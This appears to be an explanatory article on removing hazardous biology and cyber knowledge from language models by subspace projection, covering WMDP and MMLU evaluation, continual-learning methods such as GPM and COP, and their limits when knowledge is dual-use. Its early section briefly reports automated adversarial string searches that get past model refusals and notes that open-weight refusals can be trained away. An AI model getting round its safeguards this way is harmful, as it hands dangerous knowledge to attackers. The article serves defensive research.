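# Removing hazardous knowledge from language models by subspace projection, and the limits set by dual-use knowledge

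## What unlearning by projection tries to do

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Interest in it grew out of privacy law and copyright, where people ask for particular records or books to be removed from a model. Researchers now use the same techniques to remove knowledge of biological weapons or computer attacks from large language models. A model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, are not sorted by topic, so a change that weakens the unwanted knowledge usually weakens something else as well. The resulting loss of general performance is called disruption.

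Subspace projection is one way to limit disruption to the knowledge worth keeping. Before applying a change to the model, the method computes which part of the change would disturb that knowledge and subtracts that part. Researchers borrowed the idea from continual learning, where it protects a network's performance on old tasks while the network learns a new one.

### Why refusals are not enough

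Developers mostly guard against misuse by training a model to refuse harmful requests. The knowledge stays in the model, though, and people keep finding prompts that get around the refusals. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue for removing the knowledge, so that someone who gets past an unlearned model's refusals can extract little of it. They tested this with an automated search for strings of text that make a model comply. On two questions that the ordinary Yi-34B model refused, the search succeeded within 50 steps, while the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. The gap is wide, but two questions is a small sample.

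The argument is stronger when a developer publishes the weights. A company that serves its model over the internet can filter requests, watch accounts and reserve the full model for vetted virologists or security staff. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without filters and train its refusals away, so the developer can only act before release. Li and colleagues think unlearning at that point would stop people from misusing an open model "out of the box", but they leave open the harder problem of someone training the knowledge back in. Removal also hurts honest users, because much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves legitimate work as well as serious harm.

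### Forget set, retain set and the common objectives

An unlearning method starts from two collections of text: a forget set, which represents the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which represents the knowledge to keep. Ideally, according to Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) in *Negative Preference Optimization*, the model should behave like one trained on the retain set alone. For hazardous knowledge, the two sets are only samples of something much larger. Li and colleagues built their biology forget set from the research papers behind their test questions, and their cyber forget set from passages on the code-sharing site GitHub. Their retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had also gathered retain texts on harmless biology and computing, but their method worked better when the retained text had little in common with the forgotten text.

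Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on some text. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. An update is the change that training makes to the parameters, in the simplest case a small step against the gradient. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write the usual unlearning problem as the minimization of one sum:

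forget loss on the forget set + λ × retain loss on the retain set

λ sets the weight on the retain loss, which is usually the ordinary prediction loss. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss, and papers on projection commonly use one of four.

Gradient ascent reverses training by raising the prediction loss on the forget set. Because that loss has no upper limit, the procedure has no natural stopping point, and Zhang and colleagues describe a "catastrophic collapse" in which the model soon writes gibberish on every topic.

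Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats each forget text as an answer to avoid and compares its probability with its probability under the original model. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight, 2p^β / (p^β + q^β), where p is the text's current probability, q is its probability under the original model, and β is a setting. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the text becomes improbable, which makes the updates smaller.

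Fan and colleagues introduced SimNPO, which drops the comparison with the original model and uses the text's log-probability divided by its length. They argued that NPO applied too much unlearning to texts that were already easy to forget and too little to short or strongly memorized ones.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a method from Li and colleagues, works on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer passes to the next, rather than on its answers. It pushes the activations on forget texts towards a fixed random vector of large magnitude and keeps the activations on retain texts near their original values.

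On TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of invented authors, the general utility a model keeps after unlearning depends heavily on the method. Fan and colleagues measured a utility of 0.62 before unlearning, 0.00 after gradient ascent without a retain loss, 0.57 after NPO, and 0.58 after SimNPO.

When the forget and retain losses are combined in a sum, the optimizer can accept a higher retain loss in exchange for a lower forget loss. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (Entesari, Hatami and colleagues, 2025) points out that when the forget set and the retain set overlap, in wording or in meaning, reducing the forget loss can sharply raise the retain loss, and that λ gives no direct control over the damage. Projection instead prevents the update from moving in certain directions, however much doing so would lower the forget loss.

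### WMDP and MMLU

Most tests of hazardous-knowledge removal use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues published together with RMU. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Random guessing scores 25%. Publishing dangerous questions would have helped attackers, so WMDP uses proxy questions about knowledge that precedes, borders on or is a component of dangerous knowledge. Specialists wrote the questions, at least two experts from different organizations checked each one, and sensitive material was removed before publication.

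Li and colleagues tested whether the public questions are a good proxy for hazardous knowledge by using 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to print. Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after RMU. This supports the proxy for biology, but only on one model and with one method. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, since it can know the separate facts and still fail to combine them into a workable plan.

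The forget set also does not fully cover the test. *SHRED* (2026) searched the accompanying forget texts for long keywords from the correct answers and found a match for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cyber questions. Many of the matches were coincidences of wording. A method could therefore remove everything in its cyber forget set, and the model could still score well above chance on WMDP.

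Researchers usually use MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) to check how much general ability a model loses through unlearning. For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues had students collect 15,908 four-option questions by hand, many of them from practice exams, across 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. Guessing scores 25%. People without special training scored 34.5%, and the team estimated expert performance at about 89.8%. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) calls the MMLU score a "sanity check".

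The check is necessary because ruining a model is the easiest way to lower its WMDP score. A model that guessed every answer would score 25% on WMDP, the same as one that had lost only the hazardous knowledge, and a test like MMLU is needed to tell them apart. Such a test also detects partial damage. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which initially scored 58.3% on the cyber questions and 78.8% on MMLU. Their own method zeroes the weights that the forget set uses more heavily than the retain set. One setting of it lowered the cyber score to 42.9%, but MMLU fell by twelve points to 66.8%. RMU lowered the cyber score only to 47.9% but kept MMLU at 78.2%, so ranking the two by WMDP alone would put the method that did more damage to general knowledge first.

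An MMLU average can hide severe losses in two subjects because it covers 57. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but its virology score fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is chance level, and its computer security score fell from 65.0% to 45.0%. College biology lost about five points. These subjects are close to the knowledge RMU was meant to remove, and a retain set of encyclopedia articles did little to protect them.

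*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) addresses this blind spot by testing retained texts from the same field as the forget set, alongside the forget texts and general texts. It measures how far unlearning shifts the sensitivity of the loss to individual parameters on each collection. When RMU was applied to Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was 7.05% on forget texts, 6.04% on harmless texts from the same fields and 0.24% on Wikitext. The margins of error on the two larger numbers overlap. RMU therefore looks precise when judged by Wikitext, but the comparison with neighbouring biology and computing texts shows that it hardly distinguished the target from related material. Other methods in the comparison produced almost no shift on any of the collections.

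### Projection, with a worked example

A vector is a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow with a length and a direction. A subspace is everything that can be reached by adding multiples of a few chosen arrows. One arrow gives a line, and two usually give a plane. In unlearning, projection means splitting a vector into a part inside a subspace and a part at right angles to it, then discarding the part inside.

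*Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) gives the standard notation. Let U be a matrix whose columns are mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the protected subspace. Multiplying any vector by P = UUᵀ gives the part of it that lies in the protected subspace, and multiplying by I − P, where I is the identity matrix, gives the rest. If there is only one protected direction u, multiplying a vector g by I − P subtracts (g · u)u from g, where g · u is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

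The following numbers are an illustration and come from no experiment. Suppose a model has two parameters and the gradient of the forget loss is (3, 4), an arrow of length 5. A small step against it lowers the loss by the step size times 3² + 4² = 25. Now protect the direction (1, 0). The dot product is 3, so the method subtracts (3, 0) and keeps (0, 4). The remaining arrow has length 4, or 80% of the original. A step of the same size along it lowers the forget loss by the step size times 16, which is 64% of the original progress. The outcome depends entirely on which direction needs protection:

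| Protected direction | Cosine of its angle with (3, 4) | Gradient after projection | Length kept | First-order progress kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.60 | (0, 4) | 80% | 64% |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | (−0.84, 1.12) | 28% | about 8% |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | (0, 0) | 0% | 0% |

The cosine measures how much forgetting and retention use the same directions. The share of progress lost is the square of the cosine, so a cosine of 0.96 means losing about 92% of the progress. In the last row, the forget gradient lies wholly inside the protected subspace, and the method can do nothing. Real models have many more dimensions, which leaves more room for the gradient outside the protected subspace, but their protected subspaces also have many directions. Each direction added to the protected subspace can shrink what is left of the gradient but can never enlarge it.

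In exchange, projection protects the retained knowledge, but only for very small steps. If the protected direction is the gradient of the retain loss, a step at right angles to it leaves that loss unchanged to first order. Curvature adds an error that grows with the square of the step size, and the gradient changes direction over many steps, so a direction that was safe at the start may not stay safe. A developer who takes longer steps to make up for a heavily shortened gradient relies more on the first-order approximation.

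### Parameter gradients and input activations

The example did not say what kind of vector (3, 4) was, and published methods apply the same arithmetic in two different spaces.

One method projects in the space of parameter gradients. It computes the gradient of the loss on retained texts, then removes the component along that gradient from the forget gradient, which is computed on the texts to be forgotten. Each gradient has one entry for every parameter being trained, so storing many of them takes a lot of memory. The alternative is to work one layer at a time, in the space of the activations that enter the layer. A layer with a few thousand inputs has millions of weights, but a vector in its input space has only a few thousand entries.

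That the second approach can work at all follows from how a layer's gradient is built. A linear layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W to give an output h = Wx. Output number i is the sum of the products Wᵢⱼxⱼ, so nudging the weight Wᵢⱼ changes that output in proportion to xⱼ. Write δᵢ for the rate at which the loss changes with output i. By the chain rule, the gradient for that weight is δᵢxⱼ, and for the whole matrix it is

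gradient = δxᵀ

an error vector times the layer's input. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, derive this for a squared-error loss, where δ is simply the output minus the correct answer, and note that other losses change only how one computes δ. Each row of the gradient is thus a multiple of the input. Over a whole set of texts, each row is a weighted sum of the inputs those texts produce, and it cannot leave the subspace they span.

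Now let (3, 4) be the input that a forget text produces at some layer, and let the error vector be (2, −1). The gradient then has the rows (6, 8) and (−3, −4). If a retained text produces the input (1, 0), the method removes each row's component in that direction, leaving (0, 8) and (0, −4). Multiplying this matrix by (1, 0) gives zero, so a step of any size leaves the layer's response to the retained text unchanged. If the retained text had instead produced (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction as (3, 4), both rows would have become zero and the layer would not have been updated at all.

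*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (Belieni, Erthal and colleagues, 2026) compares protection in activation space with protection in gradient space. An update that has no effect on any protected input is also orthogonal to the gradient of any differentiable loss on those inputs. The converse is false, because an update can disturb individual texts in ways that cancel out in the average gradient. Protection in activation space is therefore stronger, since it holds for each text and every differentiable loss, but it is also more restrictive, because it rules out every update that relies on such cancellation. It extends from one layer to the whole network only if the inputs to that layer stay fixed, so the earlier layers need the same protection.

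In practice, retained texts produce at least a little activity along almost every input direction, so methods use an approximate null space, made up of the directions along which retained texts produce little or no activity. A common method, described in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), collects the activations of the retain set as the columns of a matrix H and computes the eigenvectors of HHᵀ, ranked by how much of the retained activity runs along each. It protects the directions above a chosen threshold and restricts updates to those below it. Raising the threshold leaves more directions available for unlearning but protects less of the retained activity. Other methods choose the subspace differently. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), for instance, uses the same subtraction to remove the dominant components of activations, which are the few directions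 along which they vary most.

The bottom row of the table corresponds exactly to a limit noted in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*. If the activations of the forget set have no component in the null space, no permitted update can change how the layer responds to them. This may be unlikely when the forget set is an invented author's biography and the protected text is a sample of encyclopedia articles, but it is a much more serious concern for virology that both a vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme would need. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) lists as an open question whether protecting harmless text from the same field leaves enough null space to unlearn anything.

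## Gradient Projection Memory, and its reuse for repeated deletions

Continual learning means training one network on a series of tasks when the data from earlier tasks is no longer available. Ordinary training does this badly because it computes each gradient from the current task's data, which doesn't show which parameters the earlier tasks depend on. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, trained a small network to read handwritten digits whose pixels they had shuffled in a fixed order, then trained it on four other shufflings in turn. By the end, accuracy on the first shuffling was 60.6%. Training on all five together gave 93.2% on the first, so the network was large enough to learn every task.

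Researchers call this damage catastrophic forgetting, and continual learning methods are designed to prevent it. Unlearning makes a model forget on purpose, but it also needs updates that change some of the model's abilities without affecting the others.

### From stored gradients to stored activations

Orthogonal Gradient Descent (OGD) records the directions that matter to old tasks. When a task ends, OGD samples some of its training examples, 200 per task in the digit experiments, and computes the gradient of the network's score for the correct answer on each one. It uses the score instead of the loss because the loss gradient is close to zero on examples the network has learned well, and so carries little information about which directions to protect. A standard procedure turns the stored gradients into mutually perpendicular vectors. From then on, OGD subtracts from every new gradient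 g its components along those vectors and updates the network with the remainder, g̃. The dot product of g̃ and g equals the squared length of g̃, so a small enough step against g̃ still lowers the new task's loss unless g̃ is zero.

After all five tasks, accuracy on the first shuffling was 79.5% with OGD and 60.6% without it. OGD's accuracy was higher when Farajtabar and colleagues divided the ten digits into five pairs and gave each pair its own output layer. Final accuracy on the first pair was then 98.6%, compared with 88.2% for ordinary training.

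The stored gradients describe the network as it was at the end of the old task, so they become less accurate as further training moves the parameters, and large learning rates did make OGD worse. Storage also grows, because every task adds more full-size gradients. Protecting old tasks can also reduce accuracy on later ones. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar digit-pair experiment with shorter training. OGD kept the first pair at 99.9%, but the last pair reached only 42.7%, compared with 91.0% for ordinary training.

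Gradient Projection Memory (GPM), the 2021 method of Saha and colleagues, stores directions in activation space instead. It relies on the fact that every row of a layer's gradient is a combination of that layer's inputs, so protecting the inputs is enough. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Train the network on the first task without any restriction.
2. Run a random sample of that task's examples through the trained network. At each layer, collect the inputs as the columns of a matrix R.
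3. Compute the singular value decomposition R = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are mutually perpendicular directions in the layer's input space, and the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … on the diagonal of Σ measure how much of the activity runs along each.
4. Keep the first k columns of U, where k is the smallest number for which σ₁² + … + σₖ² reaches a chosen share ε of the total. These columns form the memory M.
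5. During the next task, replace each layer's gradient G with G − GMMᵀ before every update.
6. When that task ends, collect its inputs and subtract the part that M already covers. Decompose the remainder and add its leading directions to M until old and new directions together reach the share ε. Then go on to the next task.

A higher threshold ε protects more of what the network has already learned but leaves less room for new learning. Suppose a layer has five inputs and the squared singular values are 81, 16, 1, 1 and 1. With ε = 0.95, the method protects two directions, which hold 97% of the activity, and leaves three free. With ε = 0.99, it protects four and leaves one. The slightly higher threshold removes two thirds of the room for new learning because the last three directions each hold only 1% of the activity. In Saha and colleagues' digit experiments, the first layer held 87% of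 the network's parameters, so they left more room there by setting ε to 0.95, compared with 0.99 in the other layers.

On ten shuffled-digit tasks, GPM reached an average accuracy of 93.9%, against 82.6% for OGD, while using about 400 times less memory. Training on all the tasks together gave 96.7%. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs that Saha and colleagues split into ten tasks, GPM averaged 72.5% and joint training 79.6%. Accuracy on each task hardly changed after the network had learned it, so the seven-point gap must have arisen while the network was learning each task.

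### What happens when tasks overlap

GPM can restrict new learning whether tasks are dissimilar or similar. Dissimilar tasks fill the memory quickly. After five unrelated image datasets, GPM had excluded 78% of the available gradient space from further updates, and Saha and colleagues noted that no new learning is possible once the memory is full. When tasks are similar, each adds few directions to the memory, but later tasks' gradients lie mostly inside it, so the projection removes most of each gradient.

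The second problem is the one that matters for dual-use knowledge, and continual learning researchers recognized it early. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, write that orthogonal projection methods "struggle or break down" when the inputs of different tasks overlap substantially. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *TRGP*, give a simple example. Suppose the second task has the same correct answers as the first, but the signs of its inputs are reversed. If weights W solve the first task at some layer, then −W solves the second. But the reversed inputs span the same protected subspace as the originals, so the projection removes all of the second task's gradient. The layer stays at W and never learns the second task. If the inputs of the two tasks are orthogonal, the projection removes nothing and the second task trains without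 restriction.

An exact formula exists for a restricted case. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, considers a network in which only a final linear layer trains, with a squared-error loss. If Δ is the total change in the weights and Σ_A is the average of xxᵀ over the inputs x of task A, then learning a later task raises the loss on A by

½ ΔᵀΣ_AΔ

This is zero only when Δ lies entirely in directions that task A doesn't use. If both tasks use a direction but need different weights along it, some loss is unavoidable for any method that keeps a single set of output weights, whether or not it uses projection. If they need the same weights along it, sharing the direction causes no loss.

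Unlearning is a harder case than most continual learning because its two goals for a shared direction conflict by design. The developer wants the model's response to the forget set to change and its response to the retain set to stay the same. By contrast, two image-recognition tasks may well use a shared direction in the same way, since an edge detector helps with both.

Later work in continual learning mostly loosened GPM's constraint. Lin and colleagues measure how much of a new task's gradient falls inside each old task's subspace and select the old tasks with the largest share. The network then learns a small matrix, used only for the new task, that rescales the weights frozen for those old tasks without changing the weights themselves. This raised average accuracy from GPM's 93.9% to 96.3% on shuffled digits and from 72.5% to 74.5% on CIFAR-100.

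Saha and Roy (2023), in *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection*, call the original constraint "too restrictive" and let part of the gradient through along protected directions. For a direction with singular value σᵢ, the method removes a share

λᵢ = (α + 1)σᵢ / (ασᵢ + σ_max)

of the gradient, where σ_max is the largest singular value and α is a setting. The strongest direction remains fully protected. With α = 1, a direction whose singular value is half the largest lets a third of the gradient through, and with α = 10 about 8%. As α grows, the method turns back into GPM.

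*Restricted Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual Learning* (2023) permits updates at an oblique angle to the protected subspace. *Beyond Not-Forgetting* (2022) permits updates along an old task's directions if the new task's gradient does not conflict with the old task's. Such updates can even improve performance on the old task. Singh and colleagues compare each new gradient with a random selection of stored ones and, depending on the similarity, apply it unchanged, project it or discard it.

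These methods are most useful when learning each task improves the other. They are less useful when the new task is meant to make the model worse at something that shares directions with what the old task needs, because loosening the constraint then allows the updates that damage the old task.

*Continual Learning in Low-rank Orthogonal Subspaces* (Chaudhry, Khan and colleagues, 2020) takes a more radical approach and separates the tasks from the start. It assigns each task its own subspace near the network's output, orthogonal to all the others. In deep networks, the gradients of different tasks stop being orthogonal as they pass back to earlier layers, so the method also constrains the weight matrices to preserve angles. Choosing the right subspace requires knowing which task an input belongs to. A developer cannot use this approach to remove knowledge from a finished language model, because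 ordinary training has already mixed the model's knowledge together.

### Continual Orthogonal Projection

In October 2026, Belieni and colleagues applied GPM to language models, using it to protect completed deletions instead of old tasks. Their method, Continual Orthogonal Projection (COP), is meant for a developer who receives deletion requests one after another and no longer has the earlier forget sets when a new request arrives. Each round of unlearning changes the same weights as the rounds before it, so it can bring deleted material back or push the model further along directions that earlier rounds have already damaged.

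Let Lᵢ be the forget loss for request i and θᵢ the model's parameters when that request ended. While processing a new request, the developer would like to minimize the new forget loss and the retain loss subject to

|Lᵢ(θ) − Lᵢ(θᵢ)| ≤ εᵢ for every earlier request i

where εᵢ is a small tolerance. The limit applies in both directions. A rise in an earlier forget loss would mean that the deleted material was coming back. A further fall would mean that training was still pushing the model away from it, which costs general performance and gains nothing the developer asked for.

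COP cannot compute these losses without the earlier forget sets, so it enforces a stricter condition that needs only stored activations. After each request, it runs that request's forget set through the model once more and extends the memory as GPM does after a task. It caps the number of new directions per layer for each request, at 256 in the main experiments. Later requests update each layer with G(I − VVᵀ) instead of G, where V is the matrix of protected directions at that layer.

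COP projects the whole gradient, including the part from the retain loss. If it projected only the forget part, training on retained texts could restore what an earlier request had deleted. The projection does not protect retained knowledge, which depends on the ordinary retain loss. Some other methods do protect it by projecting updates away from retained gradients or editing within the null space of retained texts.

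*Beyond Retention* (2026) says that computing and storing the covariance matrices GPM-style methods need is infeasible for large models, and applies projection only within small add-on matrices. COP avoids the covariance matrices by storing only the leading directions, each with one entry per layer input. Belieni and colleagues ran COP on all the weights of a 3-billion-parameter model with a single workstation graphics card, so computation and storage are less of an obstacle than *Beyond Retention* suggests, at least for models of this size.

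### The persistence theorem

Earlier guarantees for projection in gradient space hold only for very small steps. Belieni and colleagues prove something stronger for COP. Let z be a text from request i, and suppose that every input z produces at every layer, when request i ends, lies in that layer's protected subspace. Suppose also that the protected subspaces never lose a direction, that training changes only linear weights, and that every later change ΔW satisfies ΔWV = 0. Then the model's output f on z never changes again:

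f(z; θₖ) = f(z; θᵢ) for every later request k and any step sizes

The proof goes layer by layer. Given z, the first linear layer receives the same input before and after the later requests. That input is protected, so the layer's output also stays the same. Operations without trainable weights return the same result for the same input, so the next linear layer's input is unchanged too. The same argument applies to each linear layer in turn, so the network's final output for z is unchanged.

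The theorem guarantees that the model's answer stays as it was when request i ended, regardless of how good the deletion was. Any part of the deleted material that the model could still produce at that point is therefore preserved too. The guarantee also depends on three conditions, and the experiments of Belieni and colleagues violate all of them.

One condition is that the change actually made to the weights must satisfy ΔWV = 0. The experiments used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each entry of the gradient separately and also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Both operations came after the projection, so they can break this condition. For example, the gradient row (0.8, −0.6) gives zero when multiplied by the protected input (0.6, 0.8). On its first step, AdamW brings all entries to about the same size, so the row becomes roughly (1, −1). The product is then about −0.2, and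 the update changes the output for the protected input.

Another condition is that every trainable parameter be a projected linear weight. Training also changed the embeddings, which convert words into vectors, and the normalization layers' scaling factors, but COP projects neither.

Finally, protection is exact only if every layer input of the protected text lies in the protected subspace. Keeping only the leading directions leaves out part of those inputs, and rounding errors leave a small part of each update inside the subspace. Paraphrases of a deleted text can also produce inputs that the stored directions do not cover. Protection is therefore approximate in practice, and Belieni and colleagues note that the resulting drift can build up over later requests.

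### Five rounds of deletion on TOFU and RWKU

The main experiments used TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, and two Llama-3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, that had learned their biographies through extra training. Belieni and colleagues then made five deletion requests, each covering two authors and their 40 questions and answers. They tested gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and IDK, which trains the model to reply that it doesn't know, each with and without COP. All the methods included a retain loss.

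Utility combines performance on retained authors, real authors and facts about the world. Exact memorization is the share of words or word pieces in a deleted answer that the model still ranks first when given the correct answer up to that point. The table shows results after the fifth request, without COP before each arrow and with COP after it.

| Unlearning method | Utility, 1B | Exact memorization, 1B | Utility, 3B | Exact memorization, 3B |
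|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.599 | 0.97 | 0.667 | 0.99 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.159 → 0.461 | 0.30 → 0.63 | 0.224 → 0.566 | 0.12 → 0.71 |
| NPO | 0.496 → 0.532 | 0.63 → 0.56 | 0.456 → 0.571 | 0.52 → 0.56 |
| SimNPO | 0.463 → 0.517 | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.554 → 0.600 | 0.66 → 0.71 |
| IDK | 0.037 → 0.465 | 0.49 → 0.59 | 0.056 → 0.477 | 0.55 → 0.67 |

COP improved utility in all eight comparisons, but in seven of them the model also remembered more of the deleted material. This trade-off is clearest for gradient ascent on the smaller model, where utility fell from 0.599 to 0.159 without COP but only to 0.461 with it. Exact memorization was 0.63 with COP, compared with 0.30 without it. Belieni and colleagues attribute the lower memorization without COP to the collapse of the model. This is surely a large part of the explanation, since a model that has lost most of its abilities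 also predicts the deleted answers badly.

Many words in an answer are easy to guess from grammar and context, so a score of 0.63 doesn't mean that 63% of the deleted knowledge survived. Belieni and colleagues do not give the score of a model that never saw these authors for comparison. COP looks better on a stricter measure, extraction strength, which is one minus the share of an answer that someone must supply before the model completes the rest without error. For gradient ascent on the smaller model, extraction strength fell from 0.73 in the original model to 0.07 with COP and 0.03 without. With COP, then, someone had to supply about 93% of a deleted answer on average to get the rest.

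COP seemed to improve both numbers in only one case, NPO on the smaller model, and the improvement probably came from a difference in settings, because Belieni and colleagues tuned the versions with and without COP separately. Exact memorization ended at 0.56 with COP and 0.63 without, but the two runs already differed after the first request, at 0.57 and 0.67, when COP had no earlier deletion to protect and the projection did nothing. The gradient-ascent runs are a fairer test. After the first request they had the same exact memorization, 0.71 on the smaller model, and almost the same utility, so their later divergence can reasonably be attributed to the projection.

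Two existing methods for repeated deletion did worse, O³ because memorization stayed high and ALKN because utility collapsed. O³ leaves the original model untouched and adds a detector that controls when a separate unlearning module is applied. On the smaller model it kept utility at 0.576, but exact memorization remained at 0.84. ALKN encourages each request to change a different set of parameters, and its utility fell to 0.004.

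RWKU, the other benchmark, tests knowledge of real, famous people whom the model learned about during its original training, so it resembles the removal of hazardous knowledge more closely than a test on invented biographies does. The 3-billion-parameter model received five requests, each to delete its knowledge of four people. With gradient ascent alone, utility dropped to 0.004 after the fourth request and was 0.366 after the fifth, while with COP it was 0.498 and 0.485. SimNPO's final utility was 0.620 without COP and 0.720 with it, with nearly equal memorization. COP did not change NPO's final utility.

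On RWKU, most of the unlearned models had higher utility scores than the original model's 0.497, because the retain loss trained them on some of the same questions used to measure utility. A model can therefore lose more general ability than its utility score shows.

### The shrinking room for further deletions

A layer with d inputs and r protected directions has d − r directions left for change. COP never removes a direction from the memory, so this number never increases from one request to the next. For example, a layer with 4,096 inputs could be frozen after sixteen requests if each added the maximum of 256 directions. Störk gives the same rule of thumb for continual learning in general, that room runs out when the number of tasks times the number of directions per task reaches the number of feature directions.

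An update can also vanish while free directions remain, if the inputs from the new forget set already lie in the protected subspace. This could happen long before the memory is full if two deletion requests cover closely related subjects. The texts for the second request would then be hard to unlearn because they resemble those for the first.

Five requests were too few to reach the limit. Belieni and colleagues tried caps of 16, 64 and 256 directions on the smaller model. With higher caps, utility rose for every unlearning method and extraction strength stayed nearly constant, so protecting more directions did not yet interfere with new deletions.

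A related experiment on image classifiers did run into the limit. In *Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA*, Rahulamathavan, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) deleted up to 30 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, one at a time, by changing only a final layer with 64 inputs. Their method keeps each update away from the input directions that earlier updates used. The subspace left for new updates shrank steadily for about fifteen deletions, then levelled off at around 23 dimensions, and forgetting stopped improving.

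After all thirty requests, accuracy on the retained classes was 58.1% with projection and 12.7% when the updates were combined without it, compared with 60.4% originally. But even with projection, the model still recognized the deleted classes 53.8% of the time, compared with 33.8% after the first five requests. Rahulamathavan and colleagues describe the unlearning as strong, but a gap of about four points between retained and deleted classes does not support that description. Preserving accuracy on the retained classes is also less impressive when so little has been deleted.

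Belieni and colleagues did not test COP against relearning or against adversarial prompts designed to extract the deleted material. They ran each configuration once and measured forgetting on the same questions they had used for unlearning. The persistence theorem covers only updates that respect the projection, so it gives no guarantee against someone who downloads the model and trains it without the projection. COP also leaves the forget loss unchanged, so if gradient ascent or NPO only suppresses a fact, COP helps keep it suppressed during later deletions but does not remove it from the weights.

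## OrthoGrad and Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning

Early work on projection for unlearning dealt with image classifiers. *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks* (Hoang, Rana and colleagues, 2023) used projected-gradient unlearning, which protects the leading input directions of the retained images at every layer, much as Gradient Projection Memory protects an old task. The method removed 500 photographs of one class from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Test error was then 9.9%, compared with 9.8% for a network retrained without those photographs, and unlearning took 88 seconds, compared with 1,021 for retraining. *Machine Unlearning via Null Space Calibration* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) computed a separate subspace for each class. To forget one class, it trained the network to assign that class's images to the most similar remaining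 class, using only updates in the null space of all the others. A follow-up, *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), replaced the retained photographs with altered copies of the forgotten ones. Accuracy on a forgotten CIFAR-10 class fell from 64.0% to 1.4%, while accuracy on the other classes rose from 83.8% to 85.5%.

A whole image class is easier to unlearn than knowledge in a language model. Every training image has exactly one label, so the boundary between what to forget and what to keep is already defined, and the network has learned it. Success is also easy to define, because the network only has to stop giving one label from a fixed list. Hoang and colleagues deleted the forgotten classes' rows from the output layer before testing. The network can then assign the forgotten images to similar classes. After unlearning aeroplanes,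 their network mostly classified them as birds or ships, as did a network retrained without aeroplanes. A language model has no output row for virology, and a fact about how a virus enters a cell has no label that assigns it to vaccine research or to weapons work.

Hoang and colleagues encountered a form of the overlap problem when they tried to repair a network trained on deliberately mislabelled photographs. The network had to unlearn the wrong labels and still classify the same photographs correctly. They noted that plain projection would compromise the unlearning here, and in the last layer they switched to a looser constraint that Lin and colleagues had developed for continual learning.

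### One gradient for each retained example

Projected-gradient unlearning needs activation statistics from the full training set, and the developer must save these statistics when training ends. Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues (2025), in *Go Beyond Your Means*, designed OrthoGrad for people who have neither the statistics nor the data. Their example is Whisper large-V3, a speech recognition model trained on more than five million hours of private recordings. To make the model forget a voice while protecting its other abilities, an outsider has to rely on small public speech datasets.

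Most unlearning methods average the loss gradient over the retained examples, which discards information about individual examples. Suppose a model has three parameters and two retained examples, with gradients (2, 1, 0) and (−2, 1, 0). Their average is (0, 1, 0). If the forget gradient is (3, 4, 5), projecting it off the average leaves (3, 0, 5). A small step in that direction does not change the average retained loss, but it raises the first example's loss by six times the step size and lowers the second's by the same amount. Projecting the forget gradient off both retained gradients leaves (0, 0, 5), and a small step in that direction changes neither example's loss. This projection keeps 50% of the first-order progress on the forget set, compared with 68% when projecting off the average.

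The general argument starts from the set of all parameter values at which every retained example has exactly its original loss. With d parameters and N retained examples whose gradients are linearly independent, this set is a smooth surface of d − N dimensions. A very small step stays on the surface only if its direction is perpendicular to all N gradients. Following the surface exactly would require computing the gradients of the whole retain set at every step. OrthoGrad instead draws a small batch, computes one gradient per example, converts these gradients into mutually perpendicular directions, and removes the forget gradient's components along them. It then adds a share of the ordinary retain gradient. Each step uses a new batch and protects only the examples in that batch.

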